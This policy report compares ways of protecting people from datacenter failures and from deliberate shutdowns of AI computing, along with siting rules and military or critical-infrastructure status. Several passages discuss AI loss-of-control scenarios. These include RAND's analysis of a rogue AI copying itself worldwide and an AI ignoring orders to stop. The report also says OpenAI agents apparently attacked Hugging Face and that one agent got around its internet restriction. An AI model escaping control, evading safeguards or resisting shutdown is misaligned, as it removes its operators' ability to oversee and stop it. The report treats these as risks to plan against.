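| 4 | 340 | 139 (41%) | 212 (62%) |
| All | 709 | 357 (50%) | 481 (68%) |

The most important systems generally came back first, which suggests that the grades helped, but six of the 40 grade 1 systems were still down after four weeks. Three days after the fire, the government had said that recovering the 96 damaged systems would take up to a month, according to *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025). A treaty or emergency plan that requires a datacenter to stop would also need a plan for restarting it, at least if public services share the building.

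### A copy of the data and a computer to run it

The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online store where each official could keep up to 30 gigabytes of work files. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reports that it held 858 terabytes and had no backup, so the government judged it irrecoverable. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* quotes an interior ministry official as saying that G-Drive was too large to back up. That is hard to accept, because a large hard drive holds about 20 terabytes, so about 43 of them could have held a basic copy. A well-run backup would have cost more than the drives, but a national government could have afforded it.

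The same ministry official said the other 95 damaged systems had backup data. Data from the office of Yoon Kunyoung, a member of parliament, showed that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, meaning standby servers ready to take over. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 4.3 percent of the site's servers had this protection. Both claims can be true, because a copy on a disk or tape prevents permanent loss, but the service stays down until someone finds a computer to run it on.

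South Korea had also spread its government computing over three cities, Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu, which together held about 1,600 systems. Dispersal presumably kept the fire from stopping the other 60 percent. But a datacenter in Daegu didn't help a system that ran only in Daejeon. The government was building a recovery system spanning several regions, but it wasn't fully ready when the fire broke out.

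### How an outage reaches patients

The Daejeon fire disabled the system through which South Korean hospitals, clinics and laboratories report infectious diseases, and it stayed down until 28 October. Doctors reported the most urgent diseases by telephone, and within a day the national disease control agency had set up online forms for local health centres to report others. The forms recorded 3,913 cases across 21 diseases, compared with 4,098 in the official system once staff had entered the missing reports. The agency kept a reasonably good picture of outbreaks, though similar totals can't show whether any individual warning arrived late. The substitute worked partly because each report needed only a few details.

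During the heatwave of July 2022, the two datacenters at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London failed when their cooling couldn't cope. Doctors and nurses lost access to electronic records and test results and had to work on paper, and the hospitals postponed operations and appointments. Restoring all the systems took weeks. Both datacenters were in central London, so the same heat stopped them both. Moving one to open country outside London would not have been enough if it had the same weak cooling, because the heatwave covered much of England. A backup in a cooler region, or better cooling at either hospital, would have protected patients more than moving a datacenter out of the city.

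## Plans for shutting down AI datacenters in an emergency or under a treaty

The outages in Virginia and Daejeon were accidents. A government might also stop AI computing on purpose if an AI system escaped its operators' control or a datacenter was breaking a treaty. The number of people hurt would depend mainly on whether the government could stop the dangerous work without stopping everything around it.

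### When an AI system has already spread

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines an emergency in which an AI system has copied itself around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

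| Measure | Who would suffer | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Almost everyone in the affected areas, through damage to power and communications | Highly uncertain |
| Shutting down the global internet | Anyone who relies on it for banking, public safety, traffic control and much else | Probably only in part, and it would contain the AI without removing it |
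| Releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the escaped system or use up its computing power | Probably fewer people, unless the programs also got out of control | Speculative |

Electromagnetic pulses would be the most destructive option. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with them could take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Datacenter buildings would partly shield the computers inside, so the pulses might wreck power grids while leaving the AI running.

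Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had spread worldwide. Governments should therefore plan together before a crisis and, above all, try to prevent one. Moving datacenters away from cities would do little to reduce the harm from any of the three measures, because the damage would affect whole regions or the whole internet.

The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to datacenters. But Vermeer thinks these would probably be better than a pulse if the authorities knew which sites to target. It would then matter a great deal who else uses those sites.

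Vermeer's discussion of hunter programs also gives a reason not to switch off every datacenter at once. Defenders could run these programs on whole datacenters, while the escaped AI might have to steal capacity from scattered machines. A general shutdown would remove that advantage. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. Flexible measures would presumably let operators stop one model or one hall while the rest of a campus keeps running.

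### A treaty to put the chips under watch

A treaty could stop dangerous AI work before it became an emergency. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, drafted one in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ideally include nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

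The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a hundredth of what a recent leading model takes. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared, monitored facility. Colossus 2 is more than 90,000 times over that cluster limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to do 10^24 calculations, so smaller clusters pose little danger.

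Many of the chips could stay in the large datacenters where they are now, under their present owners, if inspectors could monitor those sites properly. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If a country suspected a secret project at an undeclared site, it could request a special inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and China would both have to approve each special inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Both would also keep using spies and satellites to check on each other.

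People could go on using existing AI models, such as chatbots, but wouldn't get better versions. However, a datacenter would have to switch off its chips if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing. If those chips were answering questions for a hospital, patients could suffer even though the hospital had broken no rule.

### Why the draft has no distance rule

Scher and colleagues deliberately don't require monitored datacenters to be far from cities, despite what they call the chips' "capacity for danger". They think authorities could probably shut the sites down without much collateral damage, and they note that datacenters are already often near cities. They add that other agreements might instead treat AI datacenters as military facilities because of the threat they could pose.

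This view of collateral damage is reasonable if staff shut the site down in an orderly way, but less convincing for a missile strike, which the draft allows as a last resort. Moving datacenters that already stand near cities would be expensive, but it could still be useful. A 120-day deadline is too short to build remote campuses, though a treaty could set a minimum distance from cities for new datacenters.

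The draft's only guidance on location is about access. It suggests, as an example, that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Most remote campuses would easily meet that standard.

Military status could hinder inspectors more than distance would. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want anyone monitoring their datacenters. The draft therefore gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated checks there. Scher and colleagues also give military facilities as an example of places where a rival's intelligence services may be unable to find out what is happening. If governments made all AI datacenters military facilities, the sites that most needed inspection could become the hardest to inspect. A treaty could guarantee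 inspectors a right of entry, but armed forces would probably resist it.

### From sanctions to airstrikes

Public debate about bombing datacenters to enforce an AI ban goes back to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 Time article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called for a worldwide end to large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, quoted the phrase in the title of its article *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

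Yudkowsky later clarified that he meant conventional weapons and was not calling for the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that refused to sign. He still makes the same underlying argument in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction. Scher and colleagues take the book as their starting point.

The draft treaty sets out a procedure based on a similar idea. Countries would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, a country could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by force. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

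The attacking country would also have to limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A commander could read this loose wording as putting the mission first. The law of war would still apply and might rule out a strike on a campus that does no military work.

The legal case for using force is weakest against countries that never joined the treaty. A commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member unless that country has attacked a member first. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one in the ordinary sense. Members can agree not to treat strikes on one another's datacenters as aggression, but they can't agree to that for a non-member. The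 coalition would also have no inspectors there, so it would know least about who depended on the datacenter it wanted to destroy.

To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or permanently disable all its large clusters, including those that serve the public. A year should be long enough for a hospital to find another supplier abroad, if its data can legally leave the country.

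Scher and colleagues mention tougher options that they left out. The United States and China could install switches that let each of them permanently disable the other's chips. They could also put important datacenters in third countries, where the chips could be confiscated or destroyed if a member withdrew. The choice of location in the second option is meant to make enforcement easier, but it would expose the third country's residents to any attack on the datacenters.

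### Stopping the training but not the services

Suppose a country has ten equal campuses that together use 70 percent of their computing capacity to train AI models and 30 percent to run essential services, such as hospital records. If every campus has this mix, cutting the power to stop all training also cuts off every service. If seven campuses only train AI models and the other three run the services, the government can switch off the seven without interrupting any services. Moving the campuses away from cities would not change this, so separating training from essential services protects more people in a deliberate shutdown than distance does.

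Separating AI training from other computing may also let officials act sooner. Suppose only one warning in 50 is real, and shutting down a campus that also runs hospital systems kills two patients on average. Acting on all 50 warnings would kill 100 patients to stop one dangerous AI, so officials would probably wait for better evidence, and the AI might copy itself in the meantime. If the campus only did training, the 49 false alarms would delay the company's work and cost it money, but they wouldn't harm any patients.

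In some cases an operator can use software alone to end the training jobs and leave everything else running. OpenAI did something like this in 2026, after finding that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Models already serving the public could keep running because the pause applied to training.

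The pause in September was broader. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got around a restriction on its internet access, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Many customers also want models to use tools, such as searching the web or running code, and it is unclear from this wording whether OpenAI meant their use or only its own. The August pause is therefore better evidence that training can stop while services continue.

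In both cases a company chose to stop and still controlled its own computers. An AI that had taken control of them might ignore an order to stop. A Chinese inspector would also have little reason to accept an American company's word that it had stopped. Physical separation is more useful in these situations, because someone outside can cut the power to the training site and see that the power is off.

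Installing slow network cables is an option between trusting the software and cutting the power. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users does. Scher and colleagues point out that slow cables would let a group of chips serve users but keep it from doing large-scale training. A campus with such cables could stay open during a ban, and inspectors could check the cables more easily than the software.

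Under the draft, countries should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. The rule is meant to simplify inspection, and Scher and colleagues concede that it may not be worth the inconvenience. It would keep an ordinary payment system out of an AI datacenter, but it wouldn't protect a medical tool built on a language model from a shutdown, because the tool needs AI chips and could share a hall with a training run. Protecting the tool's users would also require separating AI training from AI services.

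### Idle chips, changing uses and bigger targets

Companies would object to the cost. On a mixed-use campus, chips that users don't need at night can run training, while on a services-only campus they may sit idle. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, leaving an extra 5 percent of a one-gigawatt campus idle would tie up $1.9 billion.

A government could avoid most of this cost by separating only the services whose loss would endanger people. Hospital records and payment systems mostly run on ordinary servers, and medical AI tools probably need a small share of the chips. A company could still train models on the same campus that runs tools for writing emails or making holiday pictures, since users could do without those tools for a few days.

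A harder problem is that a datacenter's uses change. A company may finish a training run and let customers use the chips the next morning, and a hospital may start to rely on a chatbot without telling the company that runs it. The draft requires countries to update their registers of chips every 90 days, but the registers wouldn't show who depends on those chips. Operators could add the essential services at each site, and regulators could require hospitals to report which AI services they can't do without. Attackers could use the resulting list, so inspectors would have to keep it confidential. It would also sometimes be out of date, so essential services would still need a tested backup somewhere else.

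Even if AI datacenters are kept separate, closing the campus that trained a model will not stop copies already running in other countries, and the government would be left with the poor options that Vermeer describes. Closing the campus would still prevent the developer, or the AI itself, from training a more capable successor there. The government therefore has good reason to close the campus early, before copies spread, and separation makes this easier if it means that closure doesn't cut off a hospital.

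Gathering chips in fewer places also creates larger targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because chips in known places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, which may deter it from doing so. But it also endangers people who rely on services there. The draft doesn't require the largest campuses to grow, however, and small clusters could go to many different sites as long as inspectors could cover them all. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find datacenters with as few as 10,000 H100s' worth of computing. A country with a million H100s could therefore divide them among 100 sites that intelligence services could probably still find. Continuously inspecting 100 datacenters would be a lot of work, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

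## Datacenters on American military bases and as protected civilian infrastructure in Britain

Since 2025 the United States has invited companies to build AI datacenters on its military bases. Its aims include speeding up construction, earning rent from spare land and giving the bases backup electricity. Scher and colleagues suggested a different reason for military status, which a future agreement might give datacenters because of the danger they could pose. Britain left its datacenters in civilian hands but listed them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024.

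### What the United States is offering

The programme follows from two executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025. Order 14179, from January, aims to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Order 14318, from July, speeds up federal permits for large datacenters and envisages building some on federal land, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers*.

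The power to lease out parts of a base comes from an older law, Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code. It lets the armed forces rent out land they don't currently need, for at least its market value in cash or in kind. These leases normally run for no more than five years, and the military can cancel them at will. The civilian head of the service can waive both terms for national defence or the public interest, as The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains.

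In October 2025 the Air Force became the first military branch to offer land for AI datacenters, with over 3,000 acres (about 12 square kilometres) available on five bases. Two thirds of the land was at Edwards Air Force Base in the Californian desert. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) limited the offer to projects that would add more than 100 MW of electricity demand and cost at least $500 million.

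In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations: the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the datacenter company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for, build, run and eventually dismantle the datacenters, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. The Air Force then offered 12 parcels in Alaska, which cover about 4,700 acres according to Jamison (2026), *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*. In November the Army invited proposals for nine bases in nine states.

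| Bases | Offer | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold, Davis-Monthan, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst and Robins (Air Force) | October 2025: over 3,000 acres, 50-year leases | Developers decided not to bid for Arnold, where the deadline was 29 May 2026 |
| Fort Bliss and Dugway (Army) | About 2,600 acres | Exclusive negotiations since March 2026, with no final agreement for Fort Bliss in late April |
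| Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear, Alaska (Air Force and Space Force) | April 2026: about 4,700 acres | In September 2026 the Pentagon still wanted up to a dozen datacenters there |
| Nine Army bases, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | November 2026: 25-year leases, power plant required | Proposals due by 18 January 2027 |

Companies have been slow to accept these offers. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reports that bidders told the Air Force that none of them wanted the land at Arnold, in Tennessee. The Army had already chosen land for datacenters at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg by the spring of 2026. Both bases were offered again in November, which may mean the earlier search there produced no deal. The National Law Review describes the results of the 2025 offers as mixed and says developers seemed wary of federal leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and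 base security when they could build on comparable private land.

Private land has since become harder to use. In a University of Pennsylvania poll in August 2026, about three in five American adults opposed new datacenters in their area (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). According to the National Law Review, bases may now attract developers because some local planning rules don't apply there and physical security is better, though the security wasn't enough to attract a bidder to Arnold.

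### How far the sites are from homes

A base can be deep in the desert or on the edge of a city. None of the land on offer at Edwards Air Force Base is near a populated area, according to the base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers*. Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, found in contracting documents that one area under consideration at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and that several at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing. Soldiers and their families also live on many bases, so the distance to the nearest town doesn't account for everyone nearby.

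The largest known project, Carlyle's complex at Fort Bliss, is planned for far East El Paso, on the city's outskirts. It would need 3 gigawatts by 2029, more than twice the estimated IT power of Colossus 2. WTOP's *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026) places it just east of Camp East Montana, an immigration detention centre. If a fire or an attack sent toxic smoke toward the camp, the detainees couldn't leave unless their guards moved them.

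David Fitzgerald, a deputy undersecretary of the Army, said the Army chose Fort Bliss because it has plenty of unused land and because El Paso already has water and electricity infrastructure. The Air Force says it picked its first five bases for their infrastructure, their strategic importance and what its market analysis showed. Neither explanation includes keeping the datacenters away from people, and the Edwards parcels are remote because the base itself is remote.

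Private datacenters can be even closer to homes. In May 2026, officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, approved Project Baccara, a $36 billion private campus near Luke Air Force Base. Its two datacenters and gas power plant would be about 400 feet from roughly a dozen homes, according to The Copper Courier's *Arizona just approved a massive data center near an Air Force base*. The base had warned that an aircraft crashing there could cause a catastrophic fire, and the developer accepted the Air Force's safety conditions. A datacenter beside a military runway would face the same danger whether it was on or off the base, so its position on a base matters too.

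At Fort Bliss, the everyday effects of a datacenter may do more harm than the remote chance of an attack. The Army thinks gas turbines are the most likely source of power. Running 3 gigawatts of them would pollute the air on the edge of El Paso every day, and turbines at a much smaller site have already affected neighbourhoods in Memphis.

Connecting the complex to the public grid is another concern. Customers of the local utility, El Paso Electric, have never drawn much more than 2.3 gigawatts at once. If the complex disconnected at full load, the grid would lose more demand than all the utility's other customers use at their peak. A separate power plant with no grid connection would avoid this, but the turbines would still pollute the air. As of spring 2026, the Army had not decided which arrangement to use.

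### Military facility or private tenant?

The answer depends on who owns, guards and uses the datacenter. At the first five Air Force bases to host them, private companies would own and run the datacenters, mainly for commercial customers. The Air Force may buy computing from them but has not promised to. It says it will try to move the base fence so workers can reach the site without passing through the base. Where that isn't feasible, workers will have to meet the base's security requirements.

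A datacenter on a military base with its own fence, owner and customers is a private tenant. The armed forces lease it the land and may patrol the area around it, but they don't control the computing. News reports often call these projects "military data centers", which could mislead readers about who would use them. *Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026) uses the term in its coverage of the Alaskan plans.

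Fort Bliss would be less clear-cut because the datacenter would be fully mixed-use. Carlyle plans to use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure section. Fitzgerald has called the datacenter a strategic priority for the whole department.

The November 2026 offer leans further towards military use. The Army's first preference for the datacenters is hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the standards for top-secret work, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). Its second preference is large commercial AI datacenters. Even for the secure campuses, the developer has to find its own customers, and the Army doesn't commit to buying anything. Apart from its ownership, a campus built for secret government work would be close to a military facility.

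The lease also ties a purely commercial datacenter to the base through its power supply. The Army won't consider a datacenter without a power plant, and the plant must start supplying the base within an hour of a blackout and continue for at least 14 days. Suppose a plant produces 500 MW, the datacenter uses all of it and the base needs 50 MW. In a blackout, the datacenter would have to give up a tenth of its power unless the plant had spare generators. It could probably do this by pausing some training while keeping essential services running.

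The shared plant would be a bigger problem in a war, because it helped to run a base and an enemy would have a good argument for treating it as a military objective, even if every computer next door served civilians. Destroying it could stop all those computers. The Air Force's 2025 offer created a weaker tie, since the Air Force asked only for the first right to buy a datacenter's power in an outage, and only where the developer built a dedicated supply. A separate backup plant for the base would avoid the problem, but the Army would probably have to pay for it.

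Civilian customers also face the risk that the Army could end the datacenter's lease. Holland & Knight reports that the Army generally rejects any financing that limits its right to do so. Bases also tend to tighten security in a crisis, which could delay outside repair crews when customers most need the datacenter. A bank that rents computers on a base therefore needs a backup elsewhere as much as any other bank does, and perhaps slightly more.

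### What full military control would change in peacetime

If the armed forces ran a datacenter, they would decide who could enter and work there. Staff would probably need security clearances, which the United States generally grants only to its own citizens. That would seriously restrict AI companies, which employ many researchers from abroad. The military already screens owners under the existing leases. Under the November offer, the developer must be an American company under majority American ownership and control, and the Army checks each proposal for foreign influence.

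Vetting and fences help against intruders and dishonest staff on site. They do less to prevent the theft of a trained model, which is a file that a spy could copy over a network from another continent. An employee with a login might also copy it from an office hundreds of miles away. To prevent this, the armed forces would have to control everyone with remote access or disconnect the computers from public networks. Disconnection would give the strongest protection, and the datacenter could still train models or handle secret work, but it couldn't provide most civilian services, such as answering the public's questions or processing card payments.

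Military control would help more against small drones. An American company generally may not jam a drone or shoot it down, while the armed forces may do so at certain bases. Flight restrictions already cover some bases, including Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft. These powers would help against a drone taking photographs or carrying a small explosive, but much less against a wave of long-range drones like the ones that hit Yandex, and very little against a missile.

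Outsiders would know less about a military-run datacenter. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on building permits, and a site on federal land may need fewer of them. The armed forces could also classify how many chips a site held and what they were used for. This secrecy would make an enemy's planning harder, but fire services, utilities and neighbours would also know less about the site's fuel, batteries and power demand, unless the military chose to share that information.

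### Planning rights and inspection

An ordinary commercial campus can need approval from many bodies, as SpaceX's plan to build Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona, shows. SpaceX has asked for 6 gigawatts of power. The county's planning commissioners were due to vote on the application on 9 December 2026, and the state utility regulator must approve the electricity agreements. State environmental, water and geological agencies must also approve parts of the plan, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). These checks don't always work. KJZZ also cites a Reuters investigation that found the company had failed to obtain federal air permits for more than 50 gas turbines in Mississippi that power its Memphis datacenters.

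When the military leases out land on a base, residents lose some of these checks, well before the military takes over any computing. Some of the nine Army bases are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which may limit what state and local governments can regulate there. The American Homefront Project's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) describes local politicians torn between neighbours' concerns and their communities' traditional support for the armed forces. In El Paso, Fitzgerald told reporters that the Army would look for common ground with city leaders, but said "we need these capabilities, and we need to put them somewhere".

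Residents keep some influence. The Army must complete a federal environmental review before it signs a lease under the November offer, and developers must assess local opposition and explain how they would respond. In the offer, the Army also tells developers not to draw on aquifers, which is a concern in El Paso because the city shares its main water source with Fort Bliss. But the Army makes the final decision, whereas elected county supervisors decided on Project Baccara. Residents could at least argue their case to those supervisors, who still approved the project by four votes to one.

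Treaty inspections would also be difficult, since armed forces would probably resist them. A private tenant with its own fence would be easier to inspect, because inspectors could reach it without crossing the base. If the Army gets the top-secret campuses it prefers, they would probably be among the hardest datacenters in the country for inspectors to enter.

### Who wants military protection, and who objects

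Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, argues for putting datacenters on bases. He calls them "essential parts of power projection" and says "we have to protect those servers". One of his examples is the database that records every soldier's pay. This is a good reason to guard the part of the datacenter that the Army uses, but it doesn't explain why several times as much commercial computing should be beside it.

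Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for stricter security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become decisive for military power and fears that China will steal the leading models, so he wants the most important AI datacenters cut off from outside networks and guarded as closely as the most secure military bases. Cutting them off addresses theft over a network, which a lease on a base does not. But his proposal suits the few sites that train the most capable models, not the hundreds of datacenters that serve the public.

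Residents and researchers object that military control would reduce public oversight of datacenters. Kate Crawford has complained that tight security already keeps researchers out of civilian datacenters, and military control would presumably make this worse. The objection is strongest in peacetime, when a missile attack is unlikely but air pollution, water use and electricity prices affect neighbours every day.

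Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that even a rumour of fortified datacenters could alarm a rival state. The Army's plans are already public. Its November announcement included the aim of securing "Super Intelligence infrastructure", Holland & Knight reports, and its offer favours hardened campuses. An official in Beijing might well see this as an arms programme, although the Army has promised to buy nothing and most of the computing may end up serving ordinary companies.

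SMEX, the Lebanese digital-rights organisation, wants military and civilian computing kept apart so that a war doesn't draw in civilian services. The Fort Bliss project would combine them. The Army could meet much of this objection by putting its own computers in a separate building with its own power and cooling. It would gain little by taking over the commercial part, since this would strengthen an enemy's case for attacking services that civilians use and wouldn't reduce the number of people living nearby.

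The case for military control is therefore strongest for a site that does only secret work or high-stakes training, has no civilian customers and is in a place like Dugway or Edwards. The armed forces could disconnect the computers there from public networks without cutting off civilian customers. But rivals might still see the site as a threat, and a treaty would have to settle in advance how inspectors could get in.

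### Britain's listing

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in September 2024 that datacenters would join energy, water and the emergency services on the list of critical national infrastructure. The companies kept their buildings, guards and customers, and the government promised a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and help coordinating the emergency services after an incident.

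The listing gave the companies support but placed no new legal duties on them. The government proposed such duties in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in Parliament in November 2025. As introduced, the bill applied to datacenters of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company runs the datacenter only for its own use. Operators would have to take proportionate steps against risks to their systems, alert the regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a full report within 72 hours. The bill would also let ministers direct a company to act against a threat to national security.

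A threshold based on size avoids a weakness in Russia's guidance, which could put Yandex in the lowest category because its datacenters are corporate property. Even the smallest of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit, at 12 MW, would be well above the British threshold. But the two datacenters that failed at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in the 2022 heatwave were probably too small to meet it. Patients there would have had to rely on the separate security duties that already apply to large parts of the National Health Service.

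These duties are most useful against failures that operators can foresee. A regulator might ask whether the cooling can cope with a heatwave, a battery fire could spread to the servers, or a second site can take over. South Korea's government could have asked the same questions in Daejeon. But even when an operator follows the rules well, a fire can still destroy a customer's only copy of its records.

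The listing leaves physical defence largely to the companies. It doesn't provide them with soldiers, air defences or the right to shoot down drones, and it doesn't move datacenters away from homes. For Britain in peacetime this may be reasonable, since hackers and arsonists are a more likely danger than a drone attack, and good locks, police and tested backups help against both. In a war, the same datacenters would be about as exposed as Amazon's were in the Gulf. The government could then send air defences to the most important ones without taking them over, although the defences might draw fire.

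In the UAE, the head of cyber security also calls datacenters critical national infrastructure, and officials have reportedly considered protecting them with interceptors and underground halls. A government evidently doesn't need to class a datacenter as military to give it strong physical protection.

The table compares the four kinds of status. The second column covers Britain and lists the duties in the bill as introduced, and the other three cover the United States. None of the four by itself keeps a datacenter away from homes.

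| | Ordinary commercial | Critical national infrastructure | Private tenant on a base | Military-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A company | Usually a company | A company, on land it leases from the armed forces | The armed forces, or a contractor working for them |
| Guards | The company's own | The company's own, with government advice | The company's own, with military patrols nearby | The armed forces |
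| Main users | Paying customers | Paying customers | Mostly paying customers, sometimes with a military section | The armed forces and other government bodies |
| Who approves the building? | County, state and utility regulators | Local planners or ministers | The military landlord, after a federal review; local powers may be limited | The federal government |
| Special duties | Few beyond ordinary law and contracts | Manage risks and report serious incidents | On the Army's 2026 terms, supply the base in a blackout | Military security rules |
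| Protection from drones | Little | Little | Perhaps some, if the base has defences | Potentially the most |
| Access for treaty inspectors | Easiest to arrange | Easy to arrange | Possible, especially with a separate fence | Hardest to arrange |
| Lawful target in war? | Only if its military use or purpose makes it one | Same rule | Same rule, but shared power or a military section makes it more likely | Very likely |

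## Earlier rules that moved reactors, factories and computing away from cities

Neither military status nor Britain's listing sets a minimum distance between a datacenter and the nearest homes. American nuclear regulations have set one for reactors since 1962, mainly to protect people living nearby. Two other policies had different main purposes. In 1951 President Truman tried to spread factories out so that one atomic bomb couldn't destroy many of them, and since 2022 China has been steering computing towards its western provinces.

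### Three distances around a reactor

Part 100 of the American nuclear regulations puts two zones around a reactor. The owner controls access to the inner one, the exclusion area, where normally nobody may live. The surrounding low population zone must have few enough residents that the authorities could evacuate or otherwise protect them after a serious accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The rules set no maximum population for this zone because, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) explains, whether people can get out in time depends on the roads, the planning and exactly where they live.

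The third distance keeps reactors away from towns. It runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a densely populated centre with more than about 25,000 residents, and must be at least one and a third times the distance from the reactor to the outer edge of the low population zone. The edge of the centre is where the dense housing begins, even if the official city limit is somewhere else, according to *Non-seismic siting criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

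If a reactor's low population zone extends 4.5 km, the nearest such town must be at least 4.5 × 4/3 = 6 km away. Regulators may want more distance from a very large city, and they generally prefer thinly populated areas.

The 4.5 km in this example would come from a calculation. For older plants, eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* requires the applicant to assume that the core releases radioactive material, then estimate how much leaks from the containment building and how the local weather spreads it. A person at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours must receive no more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts). The same limit applies to a person who stays at the outer edge of the low population zone until the radioactive cloud has passed. The thyroid has a separate limit. Newer plants must also meet dose limits, so a reactor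 that leaks less can have smaller zones and be closer to a town.

### What could set the distance for a datacenter?

The 6 km distance can't be applied to datacenters because they have no radioactive core, but the method is more useful. A regulator would choose a severe but credible event, estimate what it would release, decide how much exposure is acceptable, and calculate how far away people need to be.

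Toxic smoke is probably the best candidate. Suppose a battery fire produces hydrogen fluoride at 27 times the safety limit 100 metres downwind, and the concentration falls with distance to the power 1.5. The concentration would drop to the limit at 100 × 27^(2/3) = 900 metres. If the operator divides the batteries into eight equal groups so that only one can burn at a time, the release is an eighth as large and the distance shrinks to 100 × (27/8)^(2/3) = 225 metres. These numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't account for how hot smoke rises. But even a 225-metre separation would rule out Project Baccara in Arizona, where homes will be about 120 metres from the site.

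CEOBS found that the measurements needed for a real calculation are still missing. Test burns of batteries and cables, and air samples from real datacenter fires, would be sensible first steps towards getting them.

The reactor rules also cover sites where an accident in one reactor could affect the safety of another. The applicant must generally assume that all the connected reactors release their radioactive material at once. An equivalent datacenter rule would assume that all the halls sharing a fuel store or battery building burn at once. Applicants for new reactors must also examine hazards from nearby military and industrial facilities. A similar rule would require the developer of a datacenter campus beside an air base to plan for stray weapons and aircraft crashes.

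The threat of a missile or drone strike could justify a minimum distance on its own, based on how far the weapon is likely to miss and how far its fragments fly. That distance would be harder to keep up to date, because the attacker chooses the weapon. Harm to the grid calls for a limit in megawatts, like the Texas one, rather than kilometres.

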